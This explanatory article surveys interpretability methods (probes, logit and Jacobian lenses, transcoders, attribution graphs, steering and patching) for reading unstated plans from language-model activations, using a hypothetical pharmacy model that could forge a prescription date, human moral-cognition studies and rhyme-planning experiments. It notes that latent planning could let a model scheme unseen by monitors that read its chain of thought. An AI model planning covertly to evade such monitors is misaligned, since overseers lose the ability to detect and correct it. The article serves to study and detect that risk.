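# Probing model activations for plans considered but never verbalized

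## What does it mean for a model to consider a plan it never states?

A large language model writes text in small pieces. Before each piece, it carries out billions of arithmetic steps, and anyone running the model can record the numbers those steps produce. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They have had some success in finding plans ahead of the text, such as the rhyme word of a line of verse before the model had written the line. It is much less clear whether the same methods can find an option the model passed over, or show what happened to it.

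In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy handles its orders with a language model that can edit the customer database. A customer asks for a refill of a strong painkiller, but the prescription expired on Monday. The model could change the expiry date on the record and ship the order. Instead, it tells the customer that the prescription has expired and offers to write to their doctor. Neither the reply nor any reasoning the model wrote beforehand mentions changing the date.

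At least four internal histories fit this output:

- The model never represented changing the date. The request led straight to a familiar kind of reply, and nothing in the internal numbers stood for the edit.
- The model represented the edit only in the course of understanding the prompt. Its instructions mentioned that the date field is editable, perhaps even that staff must not alter it, and it had to process those words like any others.
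- The model represented the edit as something it could do next, but a different reply gained strength and the edit dropped out. No assessment of it took place.
- The model represented the edit as something it could do, assessed it, and turned it down because of that assessment.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a preprint by a software engineering researcher, calls this problem behavioral underdetermination, meaning that an observed action does not settle which process produced it. An unchosen option is any available action that the model did not take, whether or not the model considered it. A rejected option is an unchosen option that the model represented as a candidate action, evaluated and turned down. Calling an option rejected requires evidence of all three steps. The difference could matter in practice because a model that considers the forgery and rejects it might decide otherwise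 if the request were more urgent, while a model that never represents the forgery would first have to think of it.

### Where an unstated plan could be

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. In the pharmacy case, attention might bring Monday's date to the position where the customer's request ends. Both steps add their output to the vector already at each position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads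 from it.

An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position while it processes an input. Sion recorded 62 of these vectors from Google's Gemma 4 31B at the last token of the prompt. Each vector contained 5,376 numbers, so this one position produced about 333,000 numbers before the model had written anything.

After its final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to choose a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Attention lets each new token draw on what the model computed at all the earlier positions. A representation that formed while the model read the prompt, which could include an unstated plan, can therefore affect a word fifty tokens later without showing in any of the words between.

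Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Like any other output, it consists of tokens that a person or a monitoring program can check. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use "latent planning" for planning that happens without such text. They say this matters for safety because a model able to plan this way could scheme without alerting the monitors that read its output. The text can also overstate what the model considered. As Sion points out, a model may write that another route exists without having worked through it while making its decision.

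When an activation is recorded just before the model outputs its answer, the answer may already be settled, and the recording procedure can't rule this out. The layers are successive transformations of the same vectors, and Sion warns against treating a signal that changes from layer to layer as though it unfolded in time like brain activity.

### From a concept to a rejection

To say that the model "considered" changing the date could mean only that its activations represented the concept. A model reading a news story about forged prescriptions will represent forgery, and presumably so will a model about to forge one. Hanna and Ameisen found this overlap in their experiments, where the internal features for a planned word appeared to represent that word in general, not only where the model was planning to write it. Finding the concept therefore does little to distinguish a model that is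 planning a forgery from one that has only understood its instructions.

A representation of a possible future has more structure because it ties an action to a result, such as "if the date changes, the order ships", but it is still not a plan. Sion draws on the psychologist Karl Szpunar and colleagues, who divide thinking about the future into simulation, prediction, intention and planning. Someone can predict that a shop will close at six, and picture the locked door, without intending to go there. The pharmacy model could likewise encode what would follow from an edit without any tendency to make one.

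Hanna and Ameisen propose a definition of planning that requires a representation with two effects. Their simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that plans its answer has a representation of "accountant" that causes it to write that word later, which they call forward planning. The same representation causes it to write "an" instead of "a" just before, so that the planned word will fit, which they call backward planning. This definition suits plans that the model carries out, but it is harder to apply to abandoned plans, because the planned word never appears and the text may contain no preparatory steps to examine.

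Rejection has the strictest requirements. The model has to represent the act as a candidate, evaluate it, and drop it because of that evaluation, so that a different evaluation would have made the act more likely. What counts as an evaluation is open to dispute. Research on decision-making distinguishes methods that work out an action's consequences from methods that rely on a cached value, a stored estimate of how well such actions have turned out before. Some systems fall in between, such as those that store predictions of which situations tend to follow which, and Sion notes that these can support flexible choices without simulating every path at each decision. Training could leave a model with a low cached value for tampering with records. If the model represents the edit and the low value then counts against it, it seems fair to call the result a rejection, though a thin one, but there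 is no rejection if the low value keeps the edit from coming up at all.

### Content, computation and guidance

Sion divides the evidence into three dimensions. Content is information in the activations about possible later states or paths. Computation covers the operations that construct, update or organize this information. Guidance is the information's causal contribution to the final choice. Evidence for one dimension does not establish the next.

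In the pharmacy example, content, computation and guidance would each need a separate test. To test for content, researchers could write two versions of the prompt, one in which the new date releases the order and one in which a second check blocks it. If the reply stays the same but the activations change with the consequence of the edit, they carry information about an action the model didn't take. But they might do so only because the prompts differ, and a classifier trained to recover the consequence may be doing the last part of the reasoning itself, using prompt information present in the activations. To show computation, researchers would have to find that the model itself worked out the result of the edit. To show guidance, they would have to alter the representation and see whether the reply changes.

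An experiment on rats shows what such evidence can look like. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks location, as rats paused at a difficult junction in a maze. The position they decoded from the neurons ran ahead of the animal, sometimes down one arm and then down the other. The neural activity therefore represented places where the rat was not, in a sequence that unfolded over time. The recordings don't show what these sweeps were for, and Sion avoids extending the mechanism to language models. The pause by itself is poor evidence that a rat is considering the alternatives, since an animal can hesitate for other reasons, or hold information about the alternatives without hesitating.

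Failure to decode something is also weak evidence that it is absent. The result applies only to a particular method under particular conditions, and the information may be present in a form that the method misses. A negative result starts to be informative only after a sensitivity control, in which the same method finds a comparable signal known to be present.

Few of these distinctions are new, and Sion presents the framework as a way of organizing evidence, not as a validated test. Sion's experiments, on routes through small symbolic graphs, addressed only content. Even together, the three dimensions don't establish that a model rejected a plan. If a representation of the edit affected the pharmacy model's reply, perhaps by making a mention of the doctor more likely, that would count as guidance, but the model might not have evaluated the edit at all.

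### The same question about people

Most human pharmacists would also leave the date unchanged and not mention it. Some may have thought of the fraud and rejected it, while others may not have thought of it at all.

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, studied snap judgments about what someone could do. Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, describes one of their stories, in which a car breaks down on the way to the airport. The driver might take a taxi, sell the car in exchange for a ride, hijack the next car or levitate and fly there. Participants judged 144 such possibilities, half of them with 1,500 milliseconds for each answer and half with no time limit. Both groups judged ordinary actions possible. People with time to reflect rarely called the immoral and irrational actions impossible,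 but people in a hurry did so almost 40% of the time. Phillips suggests that this shortcut is useful because immoral acts are rarely good solutions, so leaving them out narrows an endless list of options while losing little of value.

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the finding in a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a later study from Phillips's laboratory, found it again with 240 actions. That study also addresses the objection that haste makes people answer at random or say no. A general lean towards "no" is unlikely, because people judged physically impossible actions to be more possible under time pressure. That result would fit random answering quite well, but the correlations are evidence against randomness. For immoral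 actions, answers to differently worded moral questions ("is it acceptable?", "should it be done?") had an average correlation of 0.226 when people judged slowly and 0.829 when they judged quickly. Random answers would have lowered the second figure.

Still, the participants read every action on a screen. The hijacking was in their minds at least as a sentence they had understood, so they are closer to the model that represents an edit because its prompt mentions one. The experiments show that people in a hurry often do not treat such an act as a real possibility, but not whether they would have thought of it unprompted. People who quickly answered "impossible" could also have evaluated the act very fast.

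*Generation and Choice Rely on Distinct Forms of Value* (Morris et al.) reports nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States and finds that people make decisions in two stages. They first think of a few candidates with high cached value, meaning options that have worked well in the past, even where past success has no bearing on the present task. They then compare these candidates through deliberate planning. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews work across the cognitive sciences and concludes that the actions people consider by default are those that are both likely and generally valuable. On this account, many immoral options would be excluded before anyone weighs them, though the value that excludes them is a kind of judgment from earlier experience.

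Research on honesty, using tasks that tempt people to lie, gives a more mixed answer. *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions* (Greene and Paxton, 2009) tested whether honest people resist temptation (the "will" hypothesis) or feel none (the "grace" hypothesis). The brain scans supported grace. According to the Harvard Gazette (2009), honest participants showed no additional neural activity when they told the truth, though Greene allowed that this might not be true of every situation. However, a scanner too coarse to detect a faint temptation would have produced the same result.

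Later evidence suggests that whether honesty takes effort varies from person to person. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) describes an experiment by Speer, Smidts and Boksem in which participants looked at pairs of pictures and earned money each time they said they had spotted three differences. Half of the pairs had only one or two differences, so the researchers knew which answers were lies. More activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps to inhibit responses, went with less cheating in people who cheated often and with more cheating in people who were mostly honest. Habitual cheats therefore seem to have needed effort to answer honestly, while the others needed little. Abe points out that the activity did not distinguish an honest person about to cheat from a cheat about to be honest. The researchers could interpret it only because they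 also knew how each person usually behaved.

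## How do researchers read plans out of activations?

A model's activations are easy to record, but they are unlabeled numbers. Researchers have several methods for drawing conclusions about plans from them. These methods differ in what they require at the start and in whether they can show that the model uses the information or only that it is present.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They must first choose the property and collect examples of it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict whether a model would call a tool (an outside function such as a search engine). They ran models on requests from two benchmarks, saved the activations at several points, and labelled each example 1 if the model went on to call a tool and 0 if it did not.

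The probe turns an activation x into a probability p:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b, which Esakkiraja and colleagues leave out of their formula, shifts the total. The logistic function σ then converts the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. If p is at least 0.5, the probe predicts a tool call.

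Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and training had produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. For the activation (2, −1), the total is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5. This gives p = 0.82, so the probe predicts a tool call. For the activation (0, 1), the total is −0.5 and p is 0.38, so the probe predicts no tool call. If you plotted the activations on a graph, a straight line would separate the two predictions, which is why the probe is called linear.

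Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average penalty over all the training examples. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is −ln p when the model called a tool and −ln(1 − p) when it did not, so confident mistakes are penalized most. For the activation (2, −1), the penalty would be 0.20 if the model called a tool and 1.70 if it did not.

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can fit its training examples by luck, so researchers judge it on examples it has not seen. Esakkiraja and colleagues divided their data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen tool case than to a randomly chosen case without a tool. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They trained a separate probe for every combination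 of layer and token position they sampled, to find out how early the choice becomes readable.

A probe's high score on unseen examples doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. For instance, a request about tomorrow's weather is likely to lead to a tool call, so a probe that detected only weather words would predict quite a few tool calls correctly.

### Did the probe learn the answer by itself?

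The more powerful a probe is, the more of the reasoning it can do itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to identify which of 45 parts of speech each word had. They then created a control task by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might get tag 17 and would keep it in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

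Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn even random tags from the same activations. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy on real tags at 97.2%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers can't tell whether a probe with low selectivity relied on relevant structure. The property may still be present in the activations.

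The test relies on the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other evidence in the paper suggested it was the most selective method. Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest that the representation affects accuracy on random tags. Their linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer but 65.2% on its second, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Selectivity is best used to compare probes and layers, without a fixed threshold for passing.

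Control tasks are also hard to apply to plans, because they rely on a word recurring with the same random tag, and a whole prompt may occur only once. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffles the correct labels among its example sequences. On one task, judging whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while those trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%. Memorization or a faulty test is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a probe could still have learned a real rule that the model does not apply. In the pharmacy case, an activation might hold both today's date and the expiry date as quantities. Even a linear probe could then subtract one from the other and classify the prescription as expired, whether or not the model had compared the dates.

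### Reading activations as words

A lens converts an activation into a ranked list of words, and nobody has to label any examples. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the activation at some middle layer and treats it as though it had come from the last one:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The activation at layer ℓ is h_ℓ, and "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary and which the model normally uses to compute its token scores. The logit lens shows which token would score highest if the remaining layers added nothing.

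*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries this on a small, 34-layer open model from Google. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue it well, the model has to identify the animal. In the lower layers, the logit lens returns words like "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

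A likely reason is that the layers don't all store information in the same way. Suppose, again with two-number activations, that the final layer uses the first number for "spider" and the second for "been". A middle layer might store its spider information in the second number, and later layers might move it to the first. If the middle layer's activation is (0.2, 2), the logit lens scores "spider" at 0.2 and "been" at 2, when the scores should be reversed.

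The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for such changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one number in the final layer would change if one number in the earlier activation changed slightly. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

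$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. It covers the positions t where the small change happens, the same or later positions t′ where its effect might appear, and a collection of 1,000 ordinary texts. The readout then works like the logit lens, with this matrix inserted:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

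Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. In the two-number example, suppose J_ℓ has rows (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). Multiplying it by (0.2, 2) gives (2, 0.1), so "spider" now has the highest score. On the Google model, "spiders" was in the J-lens's list by layer 21 and ranked highest from layer 22 to layer 24.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general meaning with how the model is using it in that prompt. If a prompt asks how many legs the web-spinning animal has, a small push towards "spider" might mainly raise the score for "eight". In a thousand unrelated texts, the same push would rarely raise the score for "eight", so the link to the word "spider" should be the one that survives the averaging. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also pick up words that the model is disposed to say some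 time after the current token, which makes it useful for finding plans.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in activation space. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a word's score as the dot product of the activation and that direction, divided by a number that is the same for every word. The J-lens therefore amounts to a set of linear probes, one for each token, with weights that come from the model's own sensitivities instead of labelled examples. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a word's direction is also the most efficient one across contexts for pushing the model to say that word, as long as the push is small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

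### How the lenses compare

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a correction for each layer, but trains it to match the model's eventual output, which is the wrong target for finding unstated steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known hidden intermediate, such as the spider, and checked how highly each lens ranked it. The J-lens came first on all six, with a small lead over the logit lens for two-step factual questions and a large one for poetry and multilingual prompts.

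The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in the poetry test. The researchers took the reading at a line break, where the next token gives no information about the coming rhyme, so a lens trained to predict the output was unlikely to show it. The ranking changed when they tested how well the lenses predicted the next token, with the tuned lens performing best and the J-lens worst. The comparison comes from the team that invented the J-lens and relies mostly on one of Anthropic's own models, though the team has also published readouts for open models.

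The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of a model's layers and little more than the next token in the last few. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty in open models, follows Gurnee and colleagues in applying it two-thirds of the way through the model, for example at layer 40 of 60.

A more serious limit for research on plans is that the lens can name only single-token concepts. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stopped just before the word would naturally come. They then used the average activation at these stopping points, adjusted for what all the words have in common, as the word's direction. The template lens did read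 "blackmail" as a whole word, but it can find only words on the list.

Even with a perfect vocabulary, the readout would not show how the words relate to each other. For the pharmacy model, a list containing "date", "change" and "expired" would equally fit a plan to alter the record, a rule against altering it, or a passing thought that the customer might want it altered.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

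Researchers can also let the inventory of concepts come from the model's activity. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate one of the model's MLPs, using parts that are easier to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen give its two steps as:

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here h is the MLP's input, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP's output, and the list z in between holds the features. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes having many features active at once, so each feature tends to specialize. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer, most of which are zero on any given input. Training determines which concepts the features represent, and people name them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it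 makes more likely.

An attribution graph maps how these features influence one another on one particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record its activations, its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the amounts by which it divides vectors when it normalizes them.
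2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's version. Add an error term wherever the copy is off, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization amounts at their recorded values. What one feature passes on to another is now a simple multiple of its activation.
4. Work backwards from the output token and calculate how much each input token, feature and error term contributes directly to whatever comes after it.
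5. Discard the weak connections, then group similar features and label the groups by hand.

Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

Each connection, or edge, has a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and w is the strength of its link to the target once everything in step 3 is frozen. If an "accountant" feature has an activation of 3 and its link to a feature for saying "an" has a strength of 0.4, the edge has a weight of 1.2. If a feature for expecting an article adds 1.0 and an error term subtracts 0.3, the three edges add up to 1.9, the total input to the "an" feature. A graph therefore accounts for all of a feature's input, though some of that input may be attributed to unexplained error.

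Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for saying that word's first letter, and these feed into a feature for saying "DAG". In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for drawing such graphs of open models and described the graphs as showing a model's steps "(partially)".

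The graphs leave out some of the information that a study of rejected options would need. Because step 3 freezes attention, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that computation went through the attention patterns.

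The graphs also show only active features. If one group of features suppresses another to zero, the suppressed group doesn't appear in the graph, and this might happen to the features for a rejected plan. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they first need some idea of which ones to look for among tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing similar prompts, such as a question about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", to find features that are active in one and inactive in the other.

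Error terms can hide things too. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled spelling, the graph at the scrambled words was almost entirely error, and they couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

A graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same output differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses. When they ablated features in the original model, the effects on other features had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned, but predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. They also held attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so these experiments could not recover what the graphs had missed about those patterns.

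### Changing an activation to see what happens

An intervention tests whether the model uses what a probe or lens has found. Researchers keep the prompt the same and change only the activation, so any change in the output must come from the changed activation.

Steering adds a direction to the activation. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations from cases where the model called a tool (μ₊) and from cases where it did not (μ₋), and took the difference:

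$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from tool calls. If the averages in the two-number example were (2, 0) and (0, 1), v would be (2, −1). Adding it once to the activation (0, 1) gives (2, 0), and the probe's estimate rises from 0.38 to 0.88. A higher estimate doesn't show that the model's behavior changed, so the researchers let the model keep generating and checked whether it called a tool. As a control, they added a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and this never changed the model's choice.

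A successful push shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the direction did so on the original run. Esakkiraja and colleagues used values of α from 4 to 12, and up to 30 in one setting, so they moved activations by many times the average gap between the two groups. Shifts this large could well put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

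Ablation removes something that was already there, so its results bear more directly on what happened in the original run. For a direction v of length 1, the formula is h′ = h − (h · v)v, which removes the part of the activation h along v and leaves the rest. With a transcoder, researchers set a feature to zero and pass the resulting change on to the MLP's output. Hanna and Ameisen did this with features for planned words, then with randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Zeroing the random features only occasionally harmed the models' performance.

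An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret because the model may also encode the same information along another direction. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity.

Gurnee and colleagues also swap one concept for another. They measure how much of an activation lies along the J-lens directions for two words, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" while the model answered the question about legs, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Researchers can also use a swap to show that a word readable in the lens has no effect on a task. "Spanish" appeared in the lens while a model was continuing a Spanish passage, but the model kept writing fluent Spanish after the researchers swapped the word for "French".

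In activation patching, researchers save an activation from one run and insert it at the corresponding place in another, which doesn't require a direction. They could run the pharmacy model once with a valid prescription and once with an expired one, then copy an activation from the valid case into the expired one. If the model then shipped the order, the activation must have contained something that determines which of the two replies the model gives. Researchers wouldn't know what that was, because patching a whole vector copies everything in it. Hanna and Ameisen used patching to check a probe that could often predict which animal a model was about to introduce in a story. Patching the activations into another story rarely made the model introduce the same animal there.

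The table sets all these methods against three practical questions.

| Method | Does it need labels? | Does it show use? | Can it find a concept nobody looked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, for every training example | No | No |
| Logit lens | No | No | Yes, if a single token names it |
| Jacobian lens | No | Not on a given prompt, since its directions reflect average effects | Yes, if a single token names it |
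| Transcoder features | Not for training, but people name the features afterwards | No | Yes, if the transcoder has learned a feature for it |
| Attribution graph | Same as for transcoder features | It suggests how the model used a feature, which an intervention then has to test | Yes, among active features only |
| Steering and ablation | Only if the direction comes from labelled examples | Ablation can; steering shows what a direction is able to cause | No |
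| Activation patching | No, but it needs a second run to copy from | Yes, for the activation as a whole | No, it locates an effect without naming a concept |

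## Do language models choose a rhyme before they write the line?

The second line of a rhyming couplet must rhyme with the first, and the words before the rhyme must lead to it sensibly. A model could improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the ending first and writing towards it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, but the activations at the line break may distinguish them, because the model has then processed the first line and written none of the second.

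### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, choosing the most likely token at each step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected the model to improvise, with rhyme and topic features making "rabbit" more likely only when it reached the last word.

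The researchers drew an attribution graph back from the word "rabbit", using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of later layers as well as its own. Important parts of the graph led to the line break. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". From there, the graph led to features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

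The model never wrote "habit", but features for it were active before the second line began. So activations can show an option that a model doesn't take, and the researchers found this one without having to guess it in advance. "Habit" also seems to have been a usable alternative. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". But the rhyme sound was still available, so part of this new line may have come from that sound rather than from the "habit" features that were already active.

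So the model represented "habit" as a candidate but didn't choose it, and the graph does not show that the model evaluated and rejected it. "Rabbit" fits a line about a carrot better, so it may just have received more support.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested whether the features at the line break affected the poem. In one experiment, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They intervened at one token at a time and measured how likely the model was to end the line on a different word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. Suppressing the two features elsewhere could hardly have mattered, since they were active only at the line break, but adding "green" at another token might have had an effect, and it did not.

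The planned word also affected the words before it, which is backward planning. A second graph, traced back from "like" in the middle of the line, showed that the "rabbit" features promoted features that come before comparisons.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "peaceful night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line about "a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme, though the lines still made sense. In another example, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the feature probably represents some of the animal's meaning as well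 as the word.

The 70% figure measures how well the intervention works, not how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the others or the transcoder had no features for the words it planned. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists, and say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, so other researchers have turned to models with public weights.

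### Steering at the end of the first line

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *What's the Plan?*, studying 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering vectors made from average activations instead of transcoders. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and set aside 20 lines per family for testing. To change a poem's rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they added 1.5 times the difference between the two families' averages at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

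One of the first lines given to Gemma 2 9B ends in "a bird's wing". The model continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations differ from the third word on, well before the last word.

Steering on the last word worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme had without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where the effect was slightly weaker than on the last word.

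Success on the last word is weak evidence of a plan. Making "wing", the word to be rhymed, look like an "-ight" word resembles editing the prompt, and a model that picked its rhyme only at the end of the line would also respond to that edit. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between. They took the second line of each couplet, removed its last word, and gave the rest to the model without the first line. If the remaining words had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should tend to restore it even without the first line.

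All 23 models restored the original rhyme family more often than chance. Topic could contribute to this result without any planning, since a first line about the moon may lead to a second line about the night, which would favor "-ight". The steered couplets provide evidence against this explanation because they keep the original first line and change only the activation. Their second lines led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary second lines led to the original one. The steering vectors could still carry some meaning along with the sound, since they average over real lines of verse.

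In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of steering's effect to two attention heads. A head is one of the units in an attention step, and each has its own pattern of which earlier tokens it draws on. They steered at the line break, saved what these two heads computed, and inserted it into a run without steering. In four couplets, this reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and the steered wording. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually made a significant difference only near the end of the second line. So even in a model that responds to steering at the line break, much of the computation that produces the rhyme may happen late.

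Gemma 3 27B could use either the last word or the line break to rhyme. When the researchers blocked attention to only one of them, the model still managed to rhyme, but when they blocked both, it could no longer rhyme well.

### Readable at the line break, but seldom used

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses there. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first lines of 1,200 couplets and let them write the second lines. They trained linear probes on activations at the line break to predict the second line's final word, on average eight tokens ahead. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. At a distance of eight tokens, the control probes did no better than guessing from word frequency, while the couplet probes did far better.

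The signal was also stronger at the line break than at the first word of the new line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. For Gemma-3, this accuracy gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models had no clear gap, but the largest in each family did.

However, a probe could score highly even if the model has not chosen a rhyme. If the line break attends to the last word of the first line, its activation will contain that word's sound, whether or not the model uses it later. The probe itself could then learn that "night" is often rhymed with "fright".

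Activation patching tests whether the model relies on this information. Ma and Rui paired first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They ran the model on the "doom" version, replaced one token's activations with those from the "dread" version, and checked whether the new line rhymed with "dread". In one successful case, the model wrote about "a creaking bed". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced a token's activations at every layer.

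| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, Gemma-3-27B was the only one in which the line break clearly mattered. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B also had readable rhyme information at the line break, but showed almost no sign of using it. Each percentage comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for that to explain.

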